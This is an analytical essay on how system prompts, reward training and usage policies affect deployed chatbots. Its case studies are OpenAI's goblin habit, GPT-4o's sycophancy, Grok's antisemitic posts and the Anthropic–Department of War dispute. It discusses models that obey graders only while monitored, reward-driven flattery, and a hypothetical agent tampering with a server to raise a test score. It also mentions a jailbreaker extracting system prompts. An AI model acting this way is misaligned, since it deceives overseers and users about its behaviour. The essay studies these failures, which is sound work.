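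A model's reason for seeking approval could also matter. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further training. Their test doesn't separate the two, because both follow the grader while someone is grading. A model protecting another goal has no reason to keep obeying once graders can no longer affect anything it cares about. Telling either kind of model that its work is monitored may extend its obedience, but only to the extent that it believes the statement.

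The two-copy design could test this directly. Researchers would teach one copy of the model that graders enforce system prompts while the developer doesn't mind if models ignore them, and teach the other that graders ignore system prompts while the developer wants models to follow them. Both copies would then receive the same prohibition. If the behaviour is a habit, both should show it about equally often. If the model follows instructions for their own sake, both should mostly stop. If it seeks reward, the first copy should obey and the second should not. The experiment requires fine-tuning, so a business that only writes prompts for another company's model can't run it unless that company offers fine-tuning access.

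## Three cases from deployed products

When a product behaves badly, a company that trains its own models can change the prompt, the weights or both. OpenAI changed both after its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, and again after an update made GPT-4o flatter users. In a third case, Elon Musk's xAI blamed antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok on the prompt alone.

### How the goblins spread

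OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to include them in a check of its verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI did not find very alarming. Mentions increased more with GPT-5.4, and this time the company noticed that they clustered among users who had chosen the Nerdy personality. That personality came from a system prompt that described the model as a playful, nerdy mentor and told it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

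The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, then, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses. Users chose the personality themselves, though, so part of the difference could come from what they asked about. For example, people who want a nerdy mentor may talk more about fantasy games.

OpenAI's training records give better evidence because they allow comparisons between responses to the same task. The company compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher. This figure shows the direction of the effect but not its size, which determines how fast a habit grows. Even a small advantage can matter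 if it favours the same kind of output across most of the training data.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. It tracked mentions of creatures over training with and without the prompt to see whether the habit spread, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both. For example, with invented rates, mentions might rise from 4% to 12% of responses with the prompt and from 0.05% to 0.15% without it. Tripling the rate of a rare behaviour adds almost a fixed amount to its log odds, which is what the formula for reward training predicts for a trained habit. If the model had instead mentioned creatures because it had learned that one grader favoured them in Nerdy conversations, mentions would probably have risen little elsewhere.

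The habit probably also passed from one model to the next through supervised fine-tuning, because some of the fine-tuning examples are outputs of earlier models. OpenAI's explanation is that rewarded outputs containing goblins ended up among these examples, and training on them made goblins even more likely. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI didn't estimate how much of the habit came from this fine-tuning and how much from the original reward.

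### What each goblin remedy acted on

In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, which removed a system prompt but left the weights unchanged. Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's production traffic then dropped. Based on the earlier shares, total mentions should have fallen by about two thirds if former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned as often as everyone else did, and the remaining third would have continued.

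OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data that contained them. Both measures affect the weights of models trained afterwards, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so by then the habit no longer depended on the prompt under which reward had strengthened it.

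An instruction was therefore the quickest remedy for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and the company added a ban to the developer prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the ban appeared twice and made an exception for creatures that were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. It named the six creatures that OpenAI identified as tics, then added all other animals and creatures. Its writers apparently knew which words training had favoured, and the general ban also applied if the model switched to a different creature.

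OpenAI published a command for users who want to keep the goblins. It copies the model's instructions, deletes every line containing "goblins" and starts Codex with the rest. Anyone could use it to measure the ban's effect, by giving Codex the same tasks with and without the ban and counting how often it mentions the creatures. OpenAI published no such count, so the ban may have removed nearly all the mentions or only made them less frequent. The difference hardly matters for this behaviour, because an occasional mention of goblins is harmless.

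### A weekend of flattery

The GPT-4o case had higher stakes and moved much faster. OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished on Friday. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

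OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May described several changes in the same update, including the new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and efforts to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the primary reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check".

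A change in the mix of rewards can do this even if no grader changes its scores. In an invented example, the primary grader takes 0.3 points off a flattering response and the thumbs-based grader adds 0.5. Flattery loses 0.14 points overall if the graders are weighted 80% and 20%, but gains 0.10 if they are weighted equally. If the drift penalty $\beta$ is 0.2, training with the first mix halves the odds of flattery, and training with the second multiplies them by about 1.6. A model that flattered in 10% of its responses before training would end up at 5% with the first mix and 15% with the second.

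Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward was too easy to over-optimise. Lambert argues that when there are several rewards, reinforcement learning increases whichever is easiest to increase. This fits OpenAI's account, but OpenAI has not published how it weighted its rewards or what happened when it trained without the thumbs signal.

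OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company launched it even though some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The lack of such a test presumably mattered again on Sunday night, when OpenAI had to judge a new system prompt quickly.

### Why the prompt and the weights are hard to separate

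Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, described the cause differently when the first fix went out, writing that OpenAI had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had since found an antidote. By this account, the system prompt caused at least part of the problem.

*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) presents two versions of the prompt that a well-known jailbreaker had extracted from ChatGPT. The earlier version told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". Its replacement told the model to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". In a later correction, Willison wrote that OpenAI had confirmed the line about the user's vibe wasn't the cause of the sycophancy, that other observers had reported the line was much older than the update, and that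 the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback.

If the line was older, GPT-4o had followed it for some time without a comparable outcry, so the new weights must have contributed. The prompt could still have contributed too, because training that favours agreeable responses could make a model react more strongly to an old instruction to match the user. In that case, the flattery would need both the new weights and the old instruction. McLaughlin may also have meant a different part of the system message. Lambert notes that OpenAI had updated both the weights and the system prompt.

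OpenAI would have to test the old and new weights under each prompt on the same conversations to separate the effect of the weights from that of the prompt. Users had the new weights with the launch prompt for about three days, then with the replacement prompt for less than a day before the old weights began to return. During the rollback, different users presumably had different versions. OpenAI changed the prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", but it gave no figure for how much flattery remained. It also found that stored information about a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, so two people with the same weights and system prompt could have had quite different experiences.

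The rollback suggests that OpenAI didn't consider the new prompt a sufficient fix. It is weaker evidence about prompts in general, because OpenAI had an earlier version that worked and could restore it within a day. If every version a company has kept has a reward-trained fault, as OpenAI later found with the goblins, the company has to train the model further to remove it, which takes much longer.

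### The instructions xAI removed

xAI blamed Grok's offensive posts in July 2025 on added instructions and removed them. Users of the social network X can tag the chatbot in a thread and get a public reply. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that supplied instructions to Grok. The next day Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled it about 16 hours after the update.

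Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update had accidentally restored deprecated instructions. xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments", removing parts of the instructions to see what changed, and singled out three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, another to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines caused Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech. The company removed the old code, reworked the system and published the new prompt.

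An ablation holds the weights constant, so it is a better design than any that OpenAI described for the weekend of the GPT-4o update. But xAI did not publish how often Grok produced extremist replies with and without each line, or which posts it used for the test.

xAI's statement, reproduced on the web page *Groks instructies*, called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". Its own evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so the prompt must have brought out something that the model could already write. Before xAI published its explanation, Mowshowitz wrote in *No, Grok, No* that he was very confident a similarly mild instruction would have caused nothing like this in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. If he is right, Grok's weights made it unusually susceptible to such instructions. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated'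 into praising Hitler* quotes Musk blaming "a system prompt regression" but also describing Grok as "too compliant to user prompts", a trait that training would normally shape.

xAI made other changes around the same time. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over that weekend, according to PolitiFact, xAI also revised the public system prompt, telling Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. An observer quoted by Mowshowitz pointed out that a larger revision had removed warnings to be cautious about web results and posts on X, and suspected that xAI was also fine-tuning the model.

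xAI may also have deployed a new model. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler* describes decent evidence that xAI had quietly introduced a reasoning model that weekend. Tangermann's *Elon Boasts of Grok’s Incredible Cognitive Power* relays a report, from a person who had worked closely with Grok models, that a new version on X appeared to lack basic controls that developers usually add after pretraining. Users reported that the private version of Grok behaved normally throughout. A fault in the public bot's instructions could explain this, but so could a difference between the two models.

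### What Musk wanted from a prompt

Removing the old instructions apparently ended Grok's outburst, but Musk also wanted a chatbot that was not, in his word, "woke". According to 80,000 Hours, he announced a few hours after Grok came back that he was giving up on fixing the problem through the system prompt. He had spent several hours trying and found it too hard to get rid of MechaHitler without producing the left-leaning chatbot he disliked.

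Two weeks before the incident, Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) reported that Musk planned to change Grok's weights. He wanted Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then be retrained on the result, because he said models trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage". He was talking about Grok's general outlook, so his remark can't be taken as an explanation of the July posts.

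A few hours of trial and error by an owner with strong views about the right answer is weak evidence of what prompts can do. In a more systematic test, New York Times reporters used the API to put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the newspaper's report as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

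This is the closest any of the three cases comes to a controlled experiment, since the reporters varied the prompt and presumably kept the model the same. The prompts had a large effect, but much of it was in the opposite direction from what Musk wanted. Some of the leftward shifts could be chance variation between runs. The survey questions also didn't include the kind of hostile threads that set off the July posts, so the test has little bearing on xAI's explanation of those posts.

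The pseudonymous commentator roon, whom Mowshowitz quotes, predicted roughly this. According to roon, a prompt can give a model a political slant, but the model then becomes a "bundle of internal contradictions" because ingrained traits such as writing style and worldview are hard to prompt away. Roon suggested fine-tuning on thousands of tasteful answers to touchy questions instead. An earlier episode with Grok 3 also suggests that prompts have limited effect. In February 2025, after Grok named Musk and Donald Trump as deserving the death penalty, xAI added an instruction to stop such answers. 80,000 Hours reports that, with a little prodding, users still got Grok to suggest that Trump should die.

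Nobody has shown that reward produced Grok's politics or its remarks about Trump. Roon attributes AI assistants' usual left-liberal slant to the authoritative writing that an assistant character resembles, such as Wikipedia and news articles, which would make pretraining the main source. The Grok case is therefore better evidence about how prompts interact with trained traits in general than about traits that reward produced.

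Deleting the instructions also left their results online. Willison (2025) quotes a follow-up from xAI about Grok 4, which it launched on 9 July. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral posts and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. In response, xAI changed the prompt again to tell Grok to rely on independent analysis.

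### Company post-mortems as evidence

| Case | Suspected cause | Prompt-level remedy | Training-level remedy | Measured afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins, 2025–26 | A reward for the Nerdy personality, then reuse of outputs as training examples | Retired the Nerdy prompt; banned creatures in the Codex prompt for GPT-5.5 | Removed the reward and filtered the data, too late for GPT-5.5 | Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 and rose again in GPT-5.5; no figure for the ban |
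| GPT-4o sycophancy, April 2025 | A new mix of rewards, according to OpenAI; the launch system message, according to an employee | Replaced the system prompt on Sunday night | Restored the earlier weights from Monday | No published rates for either remedy |
| Grok, July 2025 | Deprecated instructions, according to xAI | Removed the instructions and published a new prompt | None in xAI's account of the incident | No published rates from xAI; the New York Times tested political answers only |

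None of these cases had a control group, so an improvement after a fix may have had other causes. Companies tend to act when complaints peak, and complaints often fall after a peak anyway. On 8 July users were competing to see what they could get Grok to post. When xAI switched it back on days later, fewer people may have been trying, and xAI had reworked the system as well as changing the prompt.

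The companies also chose what to count. OpenAI reported a 175% rise in mentions of goblins without giving the underlying rate, so the change could have been from one response in a million to almost three, or from one in a hundred to almost three. Companies also have a reason to blame a deleted instruction, since that implies the problem is over, while blaming the weights implies that the same fault may appear again. OpenAI's admission that its own rewards encouraged goblins and flattery is more believable because it is awkward for the company, but outsiders can't check it.

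We also can't tell from such cases how often prompt-level fixes work. Nobody writes a post-mortem when an instruction removes an unwanted behaviour before launch, or when it fails to remove one that users never notice. The public record therefore consists mostly of visible, embarrassing failures.

These companies could easily gather much better evidence. OpenAI already compares model versions on small groups of users before a launch. After an emergency, it could replay a fixed set of conversations, with users' permission, through the old and new weights under both the old and new prompts. It could then publish the rate of the behaviour in all four combinations, without exposing any user to the faulty version again.

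## How usage policies and terms of service reach a model

OpenAI and xAI described fixing the goblins, the flattery and Grok's posts by changing prompts, rewards, training data or weights. A new clause in a usage policy would have done little, because companies write those policies for people. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers "anyone who submits inputs" to its products and calls them all users, whether they chat with Claude on a phone or run a business that reaches it through a cloud provider.

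The usage policy lists what users must not do, such as design weapons or run networks of fake accounts. Most behaviour that reward produces is not on such a list. Users break no rule when a model flatters them, and following the policy may not reduce the flattery they receive. Anthropic also holds users responsible for the agents they build or deploy, including what those agents do on their own through browsers and other tools. If a coding agent tampered with a stranger's server to get a better test score, the user would be responsible under this clause, but the model would be just as likely to do it again.

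### From a rule to an output

A rule for users can still change what a product puts out if somebody acts on it. The company can enforce the rule or train on it, a developer can put it into a prompt, and users who have read it can ask for different things. The share of all conversations in which users receive some behaviour $B$ is

$$R = \sum_u q(u)\,\pi_\theta(B \mid s,u)\,[1-f(u)]$$

where $q(u)$ is the share of conversations with content $u$, and $f(u)$ is the fraction of the resulting outputs that a filter blocks. Deterrence and closed accounts change $q$, filters change $f$, and text in the system prompt changes $s$. Only training changes $\theta$.

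Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of conversations ask for something a rule forbids, the model complies with 30% of those requests, and a filter stops half of the results. Users then get forbidden output in 0.3% of conversations. If a new rule deters half of the people who ask, the figure falls to 0.15%, though the model still complies 30% of the time. But the people who give up are probably the least determined. If the rest phrase their requests better and the model complies 40% of the time, the figure is 0.2%. A company that tracked only this figure would record an improvement even though the compliance rate had risen.

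Anthropic's enforcement works on both $q$ and $f$. Its Safeguards Team monitors use and may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off users it suspects of a violation. The company also runs real-time safeguards that block some outputs. These don't match the text of the usage policy exactly, so a block doesn't necessarily mean that the user broke a rule. People who work in computer security or the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards, so two customers can send the same request to the same weights and only one may get an answer. A filter's block can also look just like a model's refusal, which makes counting refusals in a product a poor way to find out what the model learned in training.

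A usage policy makes a bad prompt if it is copied in unchanged. A model can't act on a threat to suspend someone's access, and some rules depend on facts outside the conversation. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review an AI recommendation about, say, a medication dose before it reaches the patient, but the model usually can't see whether that review takes place. A developer who wants the model to help with following the rule has to turn it into an instruction the model can carry out, such as to label every dose as a draft for a clinician.

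Developers can sometimes comply with a usage policy without relying on the model. Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. A line of text above the chat window meets this requirement whatever the model has learned, while an instruction in the system prompt meets it only if the model follows the instruction.

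### From a written principle to the weights

Companies mostly train their models on documents other than usage policies and terms of service, ones that describe how the model should behave rather than how its users should. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has what it calls a constitution. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, cites Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that training Claude to conform to the constitution makes it follow principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, credits the training with giving Claude a character and values.

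OpenAI says that when it chooses reward signals for reinforcement learning, it considers whether responses follow its Model Spec, whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. A principle in the Model Spec therefore reaches the model indirectly. For example, someone writes that the model should not flatter users, and someone else turns this into a rubric, a question that a grader can answer about a single response, such as "Does the reply praise the user's work more than the work deserves?" The grader, often another model, scores the response. Training combines that score with the others into one reward and uses it to update the model's weights.

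A written principle can change in meaning by the time it reaches a model's weights. In an invented example, a rubric deducts one point for flattery, but the grader applying it detects blatant flattery 90% of the time and subtle flattery only 10% of the time. A second grader, fitted to users' ratings, adds 0.3 points for either kind. On average, blatant flattery then loses 0.6 points, while subtle flattery gains 0.2. If each kind appeared in 5% of responses before training, and the drift penalty $\beta$ is 0.2, the idealised formula predicts that blatant flattery falls to about 0.2% and subtle flattery rises to 13%. Although the rubric penalises both kinds equally, training increases the kind that the first grader usually misses.

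In GPT-4o, the rest of the training process outweighed a written principle against sycophancy. OpenAI admitted that the updated model flattered its users even though the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged this. OpenAI hasn't said whether any grader scored flattery directly, so the rule may have had too little weight in the reward or may hardly have been included in it. The company concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and that such goals need strong tests.

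A company can also train a model on the text of a principle, so that it learns the contents as it would learn facts about geography. But the model may not act on what it has learned. Jose and Stastny's documents changed what a model said about reward hacking but didn't stop the wider misalignment that followed from learning to hack. Testing whether a model can recite its constitution therefore doesn't measure whether it follows it.

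Even when training on a principle succeeds, the model may have learned a habit, an aim of following the document, or a belief about what graders check. In the last case, it may drop the principle when it expects not to be graded.

### What happens when only the text changes

A policy's text has no effect on outputs until somebody uses it deliberately, with two small exceptions. A model with a search tool may find the new policy online and read it, as Grok 4 found the posts about its supposed surname. Later models may also absorb these documents in pretraining, because companies publish them on the web. Neither is likely to matter much compared with a reward that a company applies on purpose.

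OpenAI's policy revision of 29 October 2025 offered a rough test of whether changing the rules changes a model's behaviour. The revised *Usage policies* (2025) forbade, among other things, automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas such as law and medicine without human review. Rumours spread on LinkedIn that ChatGPT could no longer give medical or legal advice, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, denied this, writing, "Model behaviour remains unchanged" (Kanchwala, 2025, *'No Change In Our Terms', ChatGPT Exec Denies Reports Of Restrictions*). He added that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice.

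OpenAI described the revision in its changelog as an effort to bring its products under one set of rules. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) likewise called it more a change in wording than a ban, and reported in mid-November that ChatGPT still drafted contracts when asked.

This is what one would expect if a policy alone does nothing to a model, but it's weak evidence. The rules on advice had barely changed, so even a model whose behaviour tracked them would have changed little. Checking that ChatGPT still drafts contracts would also miss a moderate shift, such as longer disclaimers or vaguer answers about doses. The episode does show how easily people read a rule for users as a description of the model. Some lawyers celebrated a ban on legal advice that OpenAI had not announced and ChatGPT was not following.

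Anthropic's rule against cruelty to its models is a better example of a substantive change because it added a new prohibition. The rule, announced on 8 October 2026 and effective from 12 November, forbids users to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it will apply the rule only in extreme cases where users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The rule does not cover ordinary frustration, pushback or research on models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026).

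The rule places no requirements on the model. If a user sent the same insults on 11 and 13 November, to the same weights with the same system prompt, the distribution of replies would be the same. On its own, the text of the rule can at most lead fewer users to send insults.

Its enforcement does involve the model, though, because the main measure is that Claude can end an abusive conversation. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, notes that the rule doesn't explicitly mention banning anyone. Anthropic's general powers to suspend accounts cover any violation. A model's readiness to end a conversation has to come from its training or its instructions, so trained behaviour can limit what the policy does. If reward had made a model very reluctant to displease people, it might put up with abuse that the rule forbids, leaving the rule largely unenforced.

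Few before-and-after measurements of a change like this have been published, although outsiders could make some of them cheaply. They would choose a few hundred prompts on the subject of the new rule and send each one many times, before and after the date, to the consumer app and to a fixed version of the model through the API. Because the API version is fixed, a shift in its answers would point to a new filter. A shift in the app alone would point to its system prompt, its filters or an unannounced change of model. Only the company can measure whether users changed what they asked for. Anthropic could publish how many conversations Claude ended and how many abusive ones it let continue, before and after 12 November.

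### A contractual limit or a trained refusal?

The difference between forbidding a use and training a model to refuse it became a legal question in 2026. The US Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, had been using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

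The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) accepted Anthropic's argument that the prohibition existed only in the contract, and called the usage policy for the Department "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the Department used the models. A monitor in Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitor could not intervene. Once a model was installed, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down, and could update it only by training a new model to replace it.

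A memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model could "drift" as the company fed it new data. Neither is possible with fixed weights on a system that the supplier can't reach, and the government later backed away from the claim of backdoor access. The Department's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company with Anthropic's views to preserve the integrity of its models. At oral argument in the Washington case, it maintained that Anthropic might shut Claude off at any time, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

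The two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court set aside one designation, ruling that it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and violated the governing statute. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld another by two votes to one. Anthropic (2026) points out in its appeal brief that the designations rest on separate statutes. The statute in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the one in the D.C. case covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its function.

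The D.C. Circuit relied mainly on training when it assessed Anthropic's influence over Claude. It found that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. It answered the objection that Anthropic has no kill switch by saying that the company shapes behaviour in each new version and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). In the majority's view, the definition depends on what Anthropic does and does not require a bad motive.

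Much of this is right as a description of how models work. A supplier can train the next version to refuse something the present one does, without first changing the contract. But the court also counted a dispute over what the contract allowed as a reason to doubt whether Claude would perform. Those are separate matters, because Claude could perform or refuse a task whether or not the contract allowed it.

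| | Model trained to refuse the use | Model not trained to refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract forbids the use | The model tends to refuse, and a customer who gets round the refusal breaks the contract | The model performs, and the customer breaks the contract |
| Contract permits the use | The model still tends to refuse | The model performs |

On Anthropic's account, the two disputed uses belonged in the top right-hand cell. Deleting the clause would have changed the Department's legal position but not Claude's answers. A customer in the bottom left-hand cell has the opposite problem of holding permission that the model doesn't act on.

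In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The California court found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or was unhappy with the solution. The court didn't say whether the refusals came from the model's weights or from a filter. A company can relax a filter for one customer in an afternoon, but removing a trained refusal may require a different model.

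The Department had a way to find out which cell it was in. It and its cloud providers test every new Claude model on prompts that resemble real work before approving it for operations. Running the disputed tasks through those tests would give a refusal rate for each version, and the Department could keep the old version if a new one refused more. Some risk would remain because no set of tests covers every situation, but that is true for every supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

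Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, accepted that Anthropic restricts what Claude is used for but said the statute does not cover this. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception or subversion, and said Anthropic enforced its restrictions honestly and openly. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November.

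### When users hold the weights

Claude Gov's arrangement is unusual for a commercial model but close to normal for models that anyone can download. Meta's licence for its Llama models lists forbidden uses, and it still binds someone who runs a copy on a private computer. Other downloadable models come under general software licences with no such list. In both cases the company cannot close a user's account or read logs of what the user did. It can sue a violator if it learns of the violation, but it will usually learn of one only when the results become public.

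A company that releases a model for download has two remaining ways to make its rules affect the model's outputs. Its licence may deter some users, particularly businesses with lawyers, and the effects of its training before release are in the weights that users download. The company can also recommend a system prompt or supply a filter as a separate program, but the user decides whether to run either. A business that hosts a downloaded model can write its own usage policy and enforce it against its customers.

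Trained behaviour is less secure in a model that users can train further than in one behind an API. Even training on school mathematics weakened Llama 2-Chat's refusals in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, and someone trying to remove the refusals could presumably weaken them much further.

Corrections also don't automatically reach people who have downloaded a model. When Anthropic updated the claude.ai system prompt to improve responses about suicide, every new conversation there began with the new text. If the maker of a downloadable model discovers the same fault, it can publish a better prompt or train a better version, but people who already have the old weights can keep using them unchanged under the same licence.
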